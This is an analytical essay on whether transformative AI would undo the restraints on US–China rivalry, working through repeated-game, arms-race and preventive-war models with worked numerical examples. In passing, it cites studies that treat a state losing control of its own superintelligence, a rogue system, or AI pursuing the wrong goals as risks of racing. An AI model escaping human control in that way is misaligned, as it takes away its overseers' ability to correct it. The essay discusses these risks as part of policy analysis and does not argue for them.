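# Would Transformative AI Remove the Restraints on Great-Power Rivalry?

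## The claim and what restrains rivals today

Great-power rivalry is the competition for security and influence among the world's strongest states. The main rivals today are the United States and China, with Russia a third because of its nuclear arsenal. These states spy on one another and arm one another's enemies, but no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war. Scholars of international relations think this is partly because a hostile act can also harm the state that commits it. Four such harms matter here: a damaged reputation, lost trade, retaliation in kind, and nuclear attack.

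Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and military power as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could remove all four restraints. It might leave rivals unable to punish the leading state, and rivals who saw this coming might sabotage or attack the leader first. The argument usually concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still describes superintelligence as only a theoretical possibility.

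### The four restraints

Reputation is what others infer from a state's past conduct about what it will do next. When someone fails to repay a loan, the next lender refuses or demands security, even though that lender has lost nothing. Similarly, when a government breaks a public pledge, third countries will ask more of it before they sign anything. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) call this damage to reputation an audience cost. They add that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, so the damage depends on others having later opportunities to penalize the offender.

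Trade restrains rivals because they would lose its benefits if they fought. A country that attacks the neighbour who buys its grain and sells it machine parts loses a customer and a supplier, even if no one sets out to punish it. The harder the partner is to replace, the greater the loss. A state that could make everything it wanted cheaply at home would lose little.

Tit-for-tat means cooperating first, then copying the other side's last move. Governments follow it closely when they expel diplomats. If one expels ten embassy staff, the other commonly expels about ten in return, so the first loses its own staff abroad. A less specific threat to retaliate can also work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO airspace. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a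 NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. In both cases, restraint depends on the shadow of the future, which is how much expected later dealings affect a choice made now.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is the clearest example of deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. A government that considers bombing a rival's missile silos has to consider that submarines it cannot find could strike back. If each side has weapons that would survive the other's first strike, the near-certainty of a devastating reply deters both. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates this stand-off, known as mutual assured destruction, to the late 1950s.

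A simple formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what this restraint depends on. Let V be the value of what an attacker would win by a disarming first strike, one that destroys the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Let π be the probability that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the strike pays only if the prize exceeds

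V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, in arbitrary units, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of working is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 910. At even odds the figure is 102, and at 95 per cent it is about 6. The required prize falls because the attacker is more likely to avoid a nuclear reply, although the damage from such a reply stays the same. Leaders who regard the loss of a single city as unbearable would set D far higher, and for them 95 per cent might not be nearly enough. The paper contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, where it assumes that the winner dominates in every domain and faces no second strike. Much of the dispute is about whether that assumption is true.

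Reputation, trade and tit-for-tat restrain a state only if the country it harms can still punish it later. Nuclear retaliation requires only that some weapons survive a first strike and that leaders are willing to fire them. A state could escape one kind of restraint and remain subject to the other. For example, a country that needed no foreign goods could still be hit by foreign missiles, and one with a perfect missile shield might still want to sell goods abroad.

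### A lead, a decisive advantage and an overwhelming one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into wide use with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Patell and Guest prefer a later definition, from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. The added requirement of duration is alone enough to rule out the American nuclear monopoly, which the Soviet Union ended after four years.

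In Delaney's terms, a state has a decisive advantage if it has a negligible chance of failing to get its way against any adversary. It has an overwhelming strategic advantage if it can also do so with negligible loss to itself. Even if the United States were certain to prevail over China, a confrontation might still divert resources from a booming economy and forfeit the gains from trade, and it would put American cities at risk if some Chinese warheads remained usable. Bostrom imagined the extreme case, in which one country could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt.

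Writers often treat the two conditions as one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert writing on advanced AI, describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the leader can neutralise any adversary quickly while losing little or nothing. The doctrine's term for this is a decisive strategic advantage, but it fits Delaney's description of an overwhelming one. The difference matters because a leader with only a decisive advantage would still have something to lose.

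A lead in AI would not necessarily give a state supremacy or a decisive military advantage. Delaney notes that the United States would not gain supremacy merely by crossing a superintelligence threshold a week before China, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability, and China is unlikely to lose its standing if its systems stay nearly as good. Katzke and Futerman (2025) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. To gain one over a nuclear power, it would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation.

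### The argument, step by step

Two publications did the most to bring the argument into policy debate. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to secure a lead over China in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would use force to prevent such a lead. Despite their opposite emphases, both publications rely on roughly the same chain of premises.

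1. AI progress may compound. When AI does the research that improves AI, each system speeds up work on the next, and the result could be an intelligence explosion. Bostrom showed with simple arithmetic how this might widen a short lead. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI itself does most of the improving, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would then finish three months before its rival had even left the slow stage. The example leaves out theft and imitation, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also report the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

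2. A lead may become a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's illustration is the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks for the loss of 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could count for as much, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the analogy covers only conventional war. For nuclear-armed opponents Aschenbrenner needs a further claim, that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and mass-produced interceptors would stop whatever was left. The worry is not confined to people who want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat the threat that AI poses to second-strike forces as a reason to slow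 down. The political scientist James Fearon, by contrast, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

3. The holder of the advantage no longer needs other states' goodwill, goods or restraint. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it afterwards, since "the normal mechanisms of international pressure will no longer apply". Patell and Guest reach a similar view about reputation: a dominant state might outgrow the international system, or simply care less how others treated it. Financial penalties could lose their force too, because sums that look enormous today might be trifling after very rapid growth. They do not put the remaining cost at zero. Ruling as a tyrannical hegemon might be a poor prize compared with leading a prosperous world, though they judge this too weak to make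 a promise of restraint credible by itself.

4. Rivals foresee this. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the case they would fear most, in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. The leader's good behaviour today offers them limited comfort, because it comes from a state that still faces constraints. Nor does sincerity solve the problem, since governments change and so do the aims of the people in them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

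5. So restraint weakens before anyone has the advantage. A government that expects to lose its independence within a few years has less reason to protect its good name, or its trade with the state it fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that rivals would respond by sabotaging any bid for AI dominance, in a form of deterrence they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). One restraint keeps its full force at this stage, because the leader's nuclear weapons still threaten anyone who attacks it. Rendall and colleagues accordingly find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make a similar gamble likelier.

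The argument depends on the third step more than its proponents usually acknowledge. The step follows almost by definition from an overwhelming advantage, which leaves no consequence serious enough to restrain the holder. It follows only in part from a decisive advantage, because the holder can ignore disapproval but may still want the trade and face a small number of surviving warheads.

### Three questions that often run together

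Whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible is mainly a matter of engineering and military geography. The evidence is all indirect, consisting of assessments of how well submarines can hide, how many warheads a missile defence could stop and how securely states can isolate their command networks, and estimates of how fast AI will improve and how quickly others will catch up. As two guests told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, no state can test a disarming strike or a malware campaign against the real target, so it is extremely hard to be nearly certain that either would work. Aschenbrenner thinks a decisive advantage is likely, while Coates, according to Patell and Guest, thinks it is unlikely because so many technical conditions would have to hold at once.

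Even if a decisive advantage is possible, its holder might show restraint because it could still lose something by acting, or because its own citizens and officials objected. Formal models can show when cooperation survives even though one player has the power to end the game, and experiments can put people in that position. The historical record is harder to use. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons for years after 1945, but it also needed allies and markets, so its conduct doesn't show how a state would act if no one could punish it. Debates over later nuclear superiority have a similar limit. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds serious flaws in the case that a superior arsenal makes rivals back down in crises. If that is right, superiority never amounted to a decisive advantage, and restraint by the superior side reveals little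 about how a state with such an advantage would act. Statistical studies have the same problem because they can draw only on states that others could still hurt.

Whether governments change their conduct before anyone has the advantage depends on what they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that the advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Each doubt lowers the pressure to strike early, as does the hope of catching up later. Models of preventive war, which a state fights to stop a rival from growing stronger, show how strong the fear must be before attacking looks better than waiting. Past power shifts, expert forecasts and the present behaviour of governments and AI companies help to show how close any government is to that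 point. Rendall and colleagues argue that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but that unfounded fear of a disarming strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

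## Models of repeated dealings: what happens when one side can end them

Game theorists usually study the shadow of the future with the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised around 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

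Suppose the players are two governments that have agreed to limit some weapon, so that defecting means cheating on the limit. Cheating earns a government 5 rather than 3 if its rival keeps to the agreement, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival cheats. Each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and each get 1, when they could each have had 3 by keeping to the agreement.

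### How later rounds make cooperation pay

If the governments will meet again, each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the value of a point in the next round as a fraction of a point now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that no next round will come. A government that cares equally about all rounds, but sees a 10 per cent chance each time that the relationship will end, has a δ of 0.9. One point in every round for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 points when δ is 0.9.

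Take the harshest punishment first. Each government cooperates until the other cheats, and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, because it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again. A cheat can exploit this by alternating between cheating for 5 in one round and cooperating for 0 in the next. That pattern is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which beats steady cooperation unless 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5. Tit-for-tat therefore sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3, so it needs more patient players than the harsher punishment does.

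Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game. Experts submitted 14 programs to the first, and the 62 people who entered the second knew how the first had gone. Axelrod also proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, so tit-for-tat's wins depended partly on which programs it faced. His historical cases show that players can cooperate without liking each other. In the trenches of the First World War, British, French and German units that faced each other for long periods often avoided doing serious harm, as long as the other side did the same.

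Other cases in the book show how quickly this kind of cooperation can end. By Caesar's account, Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought his prospects were hopeless. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start to dispute their bills. Both groups stopped cooperating, without necessarily becoming more hostile, because the other party seemed unlikely to be around to reward or punish them.

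Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a far more general result. Each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest that others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In Axelrod's game this is 1 point a round, since a player who always defects never gets less. If two players are patient enough, any achievable pair of payoffs above those minimums can arise in an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. (With more players, a further technical condition must hold.) Patient rivals can therefore sustain full cooperation, a lopsided bargain or a lasting feud, and the theorem does not predict which will occur.

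A decisive strategic advantage would raise the minimum payoff its holder could guarantee itself. If a state could secure 5 points a round whatever others did, they could threaten it with nothing worse, so it would have no reason to keep an agreement worth 3 a round, however patient it was.

Cooperation also suffers if everyone knows when the game will end. If both governments know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished later for cheating in it, so both cheat. In round nine, each expects the other to cheat in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later benefit and both cheat again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. An ending that comes by chance does less damage, because no round is certain to be the last.

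Cooperation can survive even when the end is fixed. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a slight doubt about the other player's payoffs can support cooperation in a long game. Benoît and Krishna (1998) derived the folk theorems for games of fixed and unlimited length from one central result. On their account, the number of rounds matters less than whether the game has a closing stage in which players can threaten one another severely enough. Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike would provide such a stage.

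### When defection might win for good

Axelrod's analysis assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. He noted that games whose ending depends on how the players act still needed study. He suggested that such endings might even favour restraint, because someone who ruins a partner too weak to retaliate may lose the benefits that partner would have continued to provide.

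A small example, made up for this purpose and not taken from any published model, shows what can happen without Axelrod's assumption. Keep his payoffs, but suppose that a defection has a probability q of winning for good. The winner then gets 5 points in every later round. If the attempt fails, both sides defect for ever and get 1. The defector can therefore expect 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

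3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 4q), which means δ ≥ 1 / (2(1 − q)).

When q = 0, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 when q = 0.25 and to 1 when q = 0.5. A government that gives even slightly less weight to the future than to the present cannot meet a threshold of 1, and when q is above 0.5, no amount of patience is enough.

Now add a cost that the defector expects to suffer at once, in the same round as the attack, and call it c. This stands for immediate retaliation, of which a nuclear second strike is the obvious case. Cooperation now requires

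c ≥ (2 − 4δ(1 − q)) / (1 − δ).

| Chance that defection wins for good (q) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation without retaliation | Expected retaliation cost needed if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.5 | none is high enough | 2 |
| 0.75 | none is high enough | 11 |
| 1 | none is high enough | 20 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30 points and certain, permanent victory is worth 50, so cooperation holds only if the expected loss from attacking, c, is at least the difference of 20. If the chance of retaliation were one in ten, the retaliation would have to do 200 points of damage to have the same effect.

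A more patient government is easier to deter when its chance of victory, q, is below 0.5, because it has more to lose from a long feud. Above 0.5 it is harder to deter, because it has longer to enjoy the prize. If victory is certain, the loss needed to deter an attack is 4 points at δ = 0.5, 20 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99.

Retaliation can restrain a would-be winner in this example because it arrives before the victory has taken effect. A bad reputation and a trade boycott would harm the winner only in later rounds, when nobody can make it accept less than 5. AI might also weaken retaliation while making victory more likely. For instance, a technique for finding hidden submarines would raise q and lower c.

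The result depends heavily on the assumption that victory is worth 5 points a round. If ruling a hostile or ruined world were worth only 2 points, even a state certain of winning would cooperate once its δ reached 2/3. At 2.5 points, δ would have to reach 0.8, and at 3 or more, no δ below 1 would be enough. As with Axelrod's goose, trade could therefore restrain even a state that nobody could punish, unless it could seize the same goods or make them itself.

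Retaliation can also change the incentives in a single encounter. If c is above 2 and the attack cannot win anything lasting, defecting against a cooperator scores less than the 3 points from cooperating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, describes mutual assured destruction as a situation in which each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other to keep it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Without that trust, either side may still attack out of fear.

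### When today's gains become tomorrow's force

A state might refuse cooperation that would benefit it because its rival would gain more. Axelrod advised players not to envy each other's success, and he noted that the game changes completely if they care only about doing better than the other side. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both count as a draw, while a lone defector comes out 5 points ahead, so permanent defection is the best policy at any discount factor.

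Robert Powell showed in "Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory" (1991) that states can behave this way without envy. The states in his model care only about their own total gains. They first choose whether to cooperate and can then go to war, which the state that gained more at the first stage is more likely to win. If war would be so destructive that neither state would start one, an unequal deal is harmless and both accept it. If war would be less destructive, so that starting one is a real option, the state that would gain less from the deal has reason to refuse it.

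Suppose a trade deal would bring one country 10 points and its neighbour 4. The neighbour should accept if war is out of the question. But suppose the first country could use its extra wealth to raise its chance of conquering the neighbour by five percentage points, and the neighbour would lose 100 points if conquered. The neighbour's expected loss from the deal would then be 5 points, which is more than the 4 it gains.

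Powell's result implies that how much states would lose by fighting determines whether they trade as well as whether they go to war. Nuclear weapons keep those potential losses very high for today's great powers, which is one reason they can trade on unequal terms. If a technology seemed likely to let one side use force with few losses, the other would have a reason to cut profitable ties in advance, even if both governments cared only about their own prosperity.

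In Axelrod's game each round starts afresh, so a player cannot use this round's winnings to win the next one. Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos studied rivals whose gains today improve their position tomorrow in "Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?" (1996). Such rivals may fight harder over the present prize the more they care about the future, because winning it helps them win later prizes.

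Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas applied the idea to the choice between war and an armed peace in "Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information" (2000). A settlement avoids the destruction of war, but both sides must keep paying for arms and sharing what they produce. A victor no longer has to do either. War may therefore break out even when both sides understand the situation perfectly, and it becomes more likely the more they value the future.

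In an invented example, two equal rivals split an income of 10 points a round and each spends 3 on arms, so peace leaves each with 5 − 3 = 2. A war would destroy 6 of this round's 10 points and give the other 4 to the winner. With even odds, each side expects 2 points from the war, less 3 for arms, a loss of 1. In every later round the winner takes all 10 and needs no arms, so before the fight each side expects an average of 5 a round. With a discount factor of δ, peace is worth 2/(1 − δ) and war is worth −1 + 5δ/(1 − δ), so war is the better choice when δ is above 0.5. At 0.9, peace is worth 20 and war 44.

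The threshold above which lasting punishment supports cooperation in Axelrod's game also happens to be 0.5. Governments patient enough to keep the peace in that game would break it in this model, because here a single victory lasts.

Long-term damage can reverse the result. If the war cut the winner's income to 4 points in every later round, each side would expect only 2 a round afterwards, no more than it gets in peace, and war would be a mistake at any discount factor. A nuclear exchange would do this kind of damage. The result also depends on the rivals being unable to agree to disarm. If they could trust each other to stop spending 3 points a round on weapons, peace would be worth 5 a round and neither side would gain by fighting. War is therefore worthwhile in this example only if victory lasts, the damage is limited and peace requires heavy spending on weapons.

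### Models of a race to advanced AI

*The Manhattan Trap* presents the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first, so reading it in the usual order gives a different game.)

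Winning alone is worth so little because Katzke and Futerman expect it to endanger the winner too. The rival might attack before the project was finished, the state might lose control of its own system, and the few people in charge of that system might overthrow democracy at home. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive should take these risks especially seriously, since a rogue system or a group planning a coup would have the same power.

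With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But that threshold rises with the value of winning alone, reaching even odds if a lone victory is worth 9 points instead of 2. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would do better to race however much it trusted its rival. The paper's hopeful conclusion therefore holds only if leaders believe that mutual restraint is better than winning, and many advocates of racing believe that winning is better.

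Katzke and Futerman also give a numerical example that favours racing. In it, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence they built, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if they did not. If they regard loss of control and Chinese supremacy as equally bad, building is the safer choice. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup, both of which favour restraint. Still, the confidence in Chinese restraint needed to hold back is 90 per cent here, compared with 11 per cent in another example in the same paper.

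Reputation plays only a small part even in this relatively hopeful account. A leader who publicly promised restraint would lose credibility by breaking the promise, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on inspection, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see that the other is holding back. They think inspection is feasible because the necessary data centres would be hard to hide.

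In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) do not assume at the outset which game the states are playing. Two countries each choose between steady and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both face a shared expected harm, here called h, from accidents, misuse or conflict.

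A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > h.

If h is larger than the left-hand side, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration is one too. Once a rival has accelerated, a country cannot avoid the shared harm by staying cautious.

Abraham and colleagues assume that B, the value of coming second, is positive because AGI would eventually spread to the country that lost the race. This is a mild form of defeat. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The advantage from accelerating is then 20, and a shared cost of 30 makes caution stable. If coming second instead meant subjugation, worth −100, the advantage would rise to 50 and a shared cost of 30 would no longer be enough. Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore make restraint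 unstable even if people think AGI is no more or less dangerous than before.

The study then lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, which happens by chance. Meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Abraham and colleagues find that caution can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if ordinary progress yields higher returns when both are cautious than when both race.

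Their formula shows how unlikely AGI must be for caution to hold. In one example, the countries receive Axelrod's payoffs while they wait (3 each for mutual caution, 1 each for mutual acceleration, 5 for accelerating alone). If the advantage from accelerating is 20 and the shared cost is 10, caution holds as long as AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next round. If the advantage is 200, the chance has to be below about 11 per cent. Restraint that looks secure while AGI seems distant could therefore fail as leaders start to think it is close, even before anyone has built it.

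These figures probably overstate the case for restraint. In the model, a country that accelerates improves its odds only until its rival responds one round later, and then keeps no lead. If AI progress compounded, as advocates of racing expect, the head start would carry over and the rival's response would come too late to cancel it. The rival would also have to notice the acceleration in time. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information and a changing probability of AGI could alter their results.

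*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, begins with a one-round game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. His result for repeated play is the opposite of Axelrod's but consistent with Skaperdas and Syropoulos's. He finds possible conditions for cooperation only after he includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

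Shared danger favours restraint in all three of these models, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares two values of the AGI prize: the value at which deploying a system would be worth the risk on its merits, and the lower value at which fear of the rival makes a state deploy anyway. The paper calls the range between them the suicide region, where states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. A worse catastrophe raises the first value but not the second, so the region grows. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains why: everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize.

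The two conclusions rest on different expectations about the rival. If the rival will race whatever happens, a state cannot avoid the shared danger by holding back, so the danger does not affect its decision. The same thing happens in the model by Abraham and colleagues once one country has accelerated. If the rival would hold back in return, restraint removes the danger, and the worse the possible catastrophe, the more attractive restraint becomes. Better evidence about the risks of AGI would therefore do little to slow a race between two governments if each were convinced the other would never stop.

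## Models of shifting power: preventive war and promises that cannot be enforced

In the race models, governments choose among a few fixed actions, such as accelerating or holding back. Real governments can also bargain, trading territory, money or technology for peace. That makes war harder to explain, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

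Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 points. The stronger state would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and fighting would lose each side 10 points. The stronger state then expects 60 points from a war and the weaker state 20. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 points leaves both better off than fighting.

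Fearon therefore argued that to explain a war, we must identify what kept the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred to fighting. It is not enough to say that no world government stops states from attacking, or that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost. He offered two main reasons why states fail to find such a deal.

The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and it has reason to exaggerate them. If the weaker state in the example wrongly thought it had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 50 points, and the stronger state would refuse. Talking may not correct the mistake, because a bluffing state would make the same claims as an honest one.

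The second answer is a commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Tit-for-tat does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

States face the gunslingers' problem if striking first brings a large enough military advantage. Suppose a state would win 70 per cent of the time by striking first and 30 per cent by striking second. Under any peaceful split, at least one side would then gain by attacking, unless the two sides' war costs add up to at least 40 per cent of the value of what they are disputing. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed that attacking first brought an extreme advantage, yet their countries had been at peace for years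 with the same weapons.

### When power shifts faster than a deal can compensate

A preventive war is also a commitment problem. Fearon pointed out that a rising state would rather make concessions than fight while it is still weak, but it cannot bind itself to go on making them once it is strong. The declining state may therefore attack because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", rather than because it expects the rising state to attack later, as the usual account holds. He gives the war over Kuwait as an example. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil trade would have had great bargaining power over it.

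Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) states the general condition. Let B be the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each could expect to secure by fighting now, and let M₁′ be what the rising state, state 1, could secure by fighting next round. War follows if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one round. The right side is the gain from peace, or what remains after each state receives as much as it could have won by force. When the shift is larger than the gain, the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to prevent an attack. It could promise to accept less than M₁′ later, but it would then profit from breaking the promise.

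This example is based on Fearon's model and uses invented figures. Two states divide a prize worth 1 point a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 points in all, and the winner of a war keeps it forever. The declining state has a 0.5 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.05 from the next round on. Fighting would reduce its payoff by c points.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 5 − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this round is the whole prize, worth 1 point. Next round, a war would be worth only 0.5 − c to it. If c is 0.5 or more, its threat to fight is then empty and the rising state can take everything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 point, and the declining state attacks if war costs it less than 4. (If c is below 0.5, the rising state has to leave it a little, but attacking is still better.)

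Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45 and stays there. The rising state must still leave it as much as it could expect from a later war, so waiting can be worth 1 + 0.9(4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c. This exceeds the 5 − c it would expect from attacking now, so the declining state does not attack, however small c is.

| Declining state's chance of winning from next round on | It attacks now if war would cost it less than |
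|---|---|
| 0.45 | it never attacks |
| 0.43 | 1.3 |
| 0.42 | 2.2 |
| 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 4 |

In this model, a sudden fall of ten percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning is as dangerous as a sudden fall of 45. The speed of the decline matters more than the final balance of power. If the chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps, one per round, the declining state would never attack, because the rising state could compensate it for each small loss. The early concessions would have to be large. If the declining state lost 1 point by fighting, it would need 85 per cent of the first round's prize to keep the peace. An intelligence explosion would resemble the sudden fall. Rendall and colleagues also consider whether superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, which would be closer to the gradual decline.

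Even when the fall is sudden, there is a deal that both sides prefer. Suppose war would take 1 point from each side. If the rising state could commit to leaving the declining state a third of the prize in every later round, waiting would be worth 4 points to the declining state, the same as fighting. The rising state would expect 6 points instead of the 4 it would get from war, but the two sides fight because no one can enforce the deal.

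Whether there is war also depends on who sets the terms. In the example, the rising state takes as much as it can in later rounds. Powell's condition is stricter, because it requires that there would be war even if the rising state gave up the whole gain from peace. By that test, war is unavoidable in the example only if each side's losses from fighting would be less than about 1.9 points. If they would be between 1.9 and 4, the rising state could keep the peace by bargaining less hard.

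Bargaining is harder still when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured in 1967. A state that gives up such ground is weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon showed in a later model that the weaker side will keep conceding as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, but a large shift can bring war. Powell found that if a war would destroy a fraction d of the value in dispute, the shift leads to war only if it changes the chance of winning by more than about d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. In negotiations over AI, a shipment of chips might shift power only slightly, while the transfer of a system that could start an intelligence explosion might shift it a great deal.

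### What nuclear costs do to the result

Powell's model of preventive war leads to the same formula. If the states are very patient, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy half, the chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. In this model, no shift of power justifies a war as destructive as a large nuclear exchange.

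The worked example gives a similar answer in terms of risk. Suppose the declining state would lose 1 point from the attack itself and another 100 from a nuclear reply. It will accept an expected loss of up to 4 points, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of a nuclear reply below 3 per cent. Few governments could be that confident about open war, though they might be about covert sabotage.

Both results assume that the worst outcome for the declining state is to end up with nothing, but its leaders might consider subjugation far worse. Suppose they count it as a loss of 100 points, whether it follows defeat in a war now or comes without a fight next round. Attacking still leaves them a 50 per cent chance of being subjugated, but waiting makes it certain. The most they would sacrifice to fight a war rises from 4 points to 44, and they would attack even if the chance of a nuclear reply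 were as high as 43 per cent. The protection nuclear weapons give the leading state therefore depends on what its rivals think that state would do to them.

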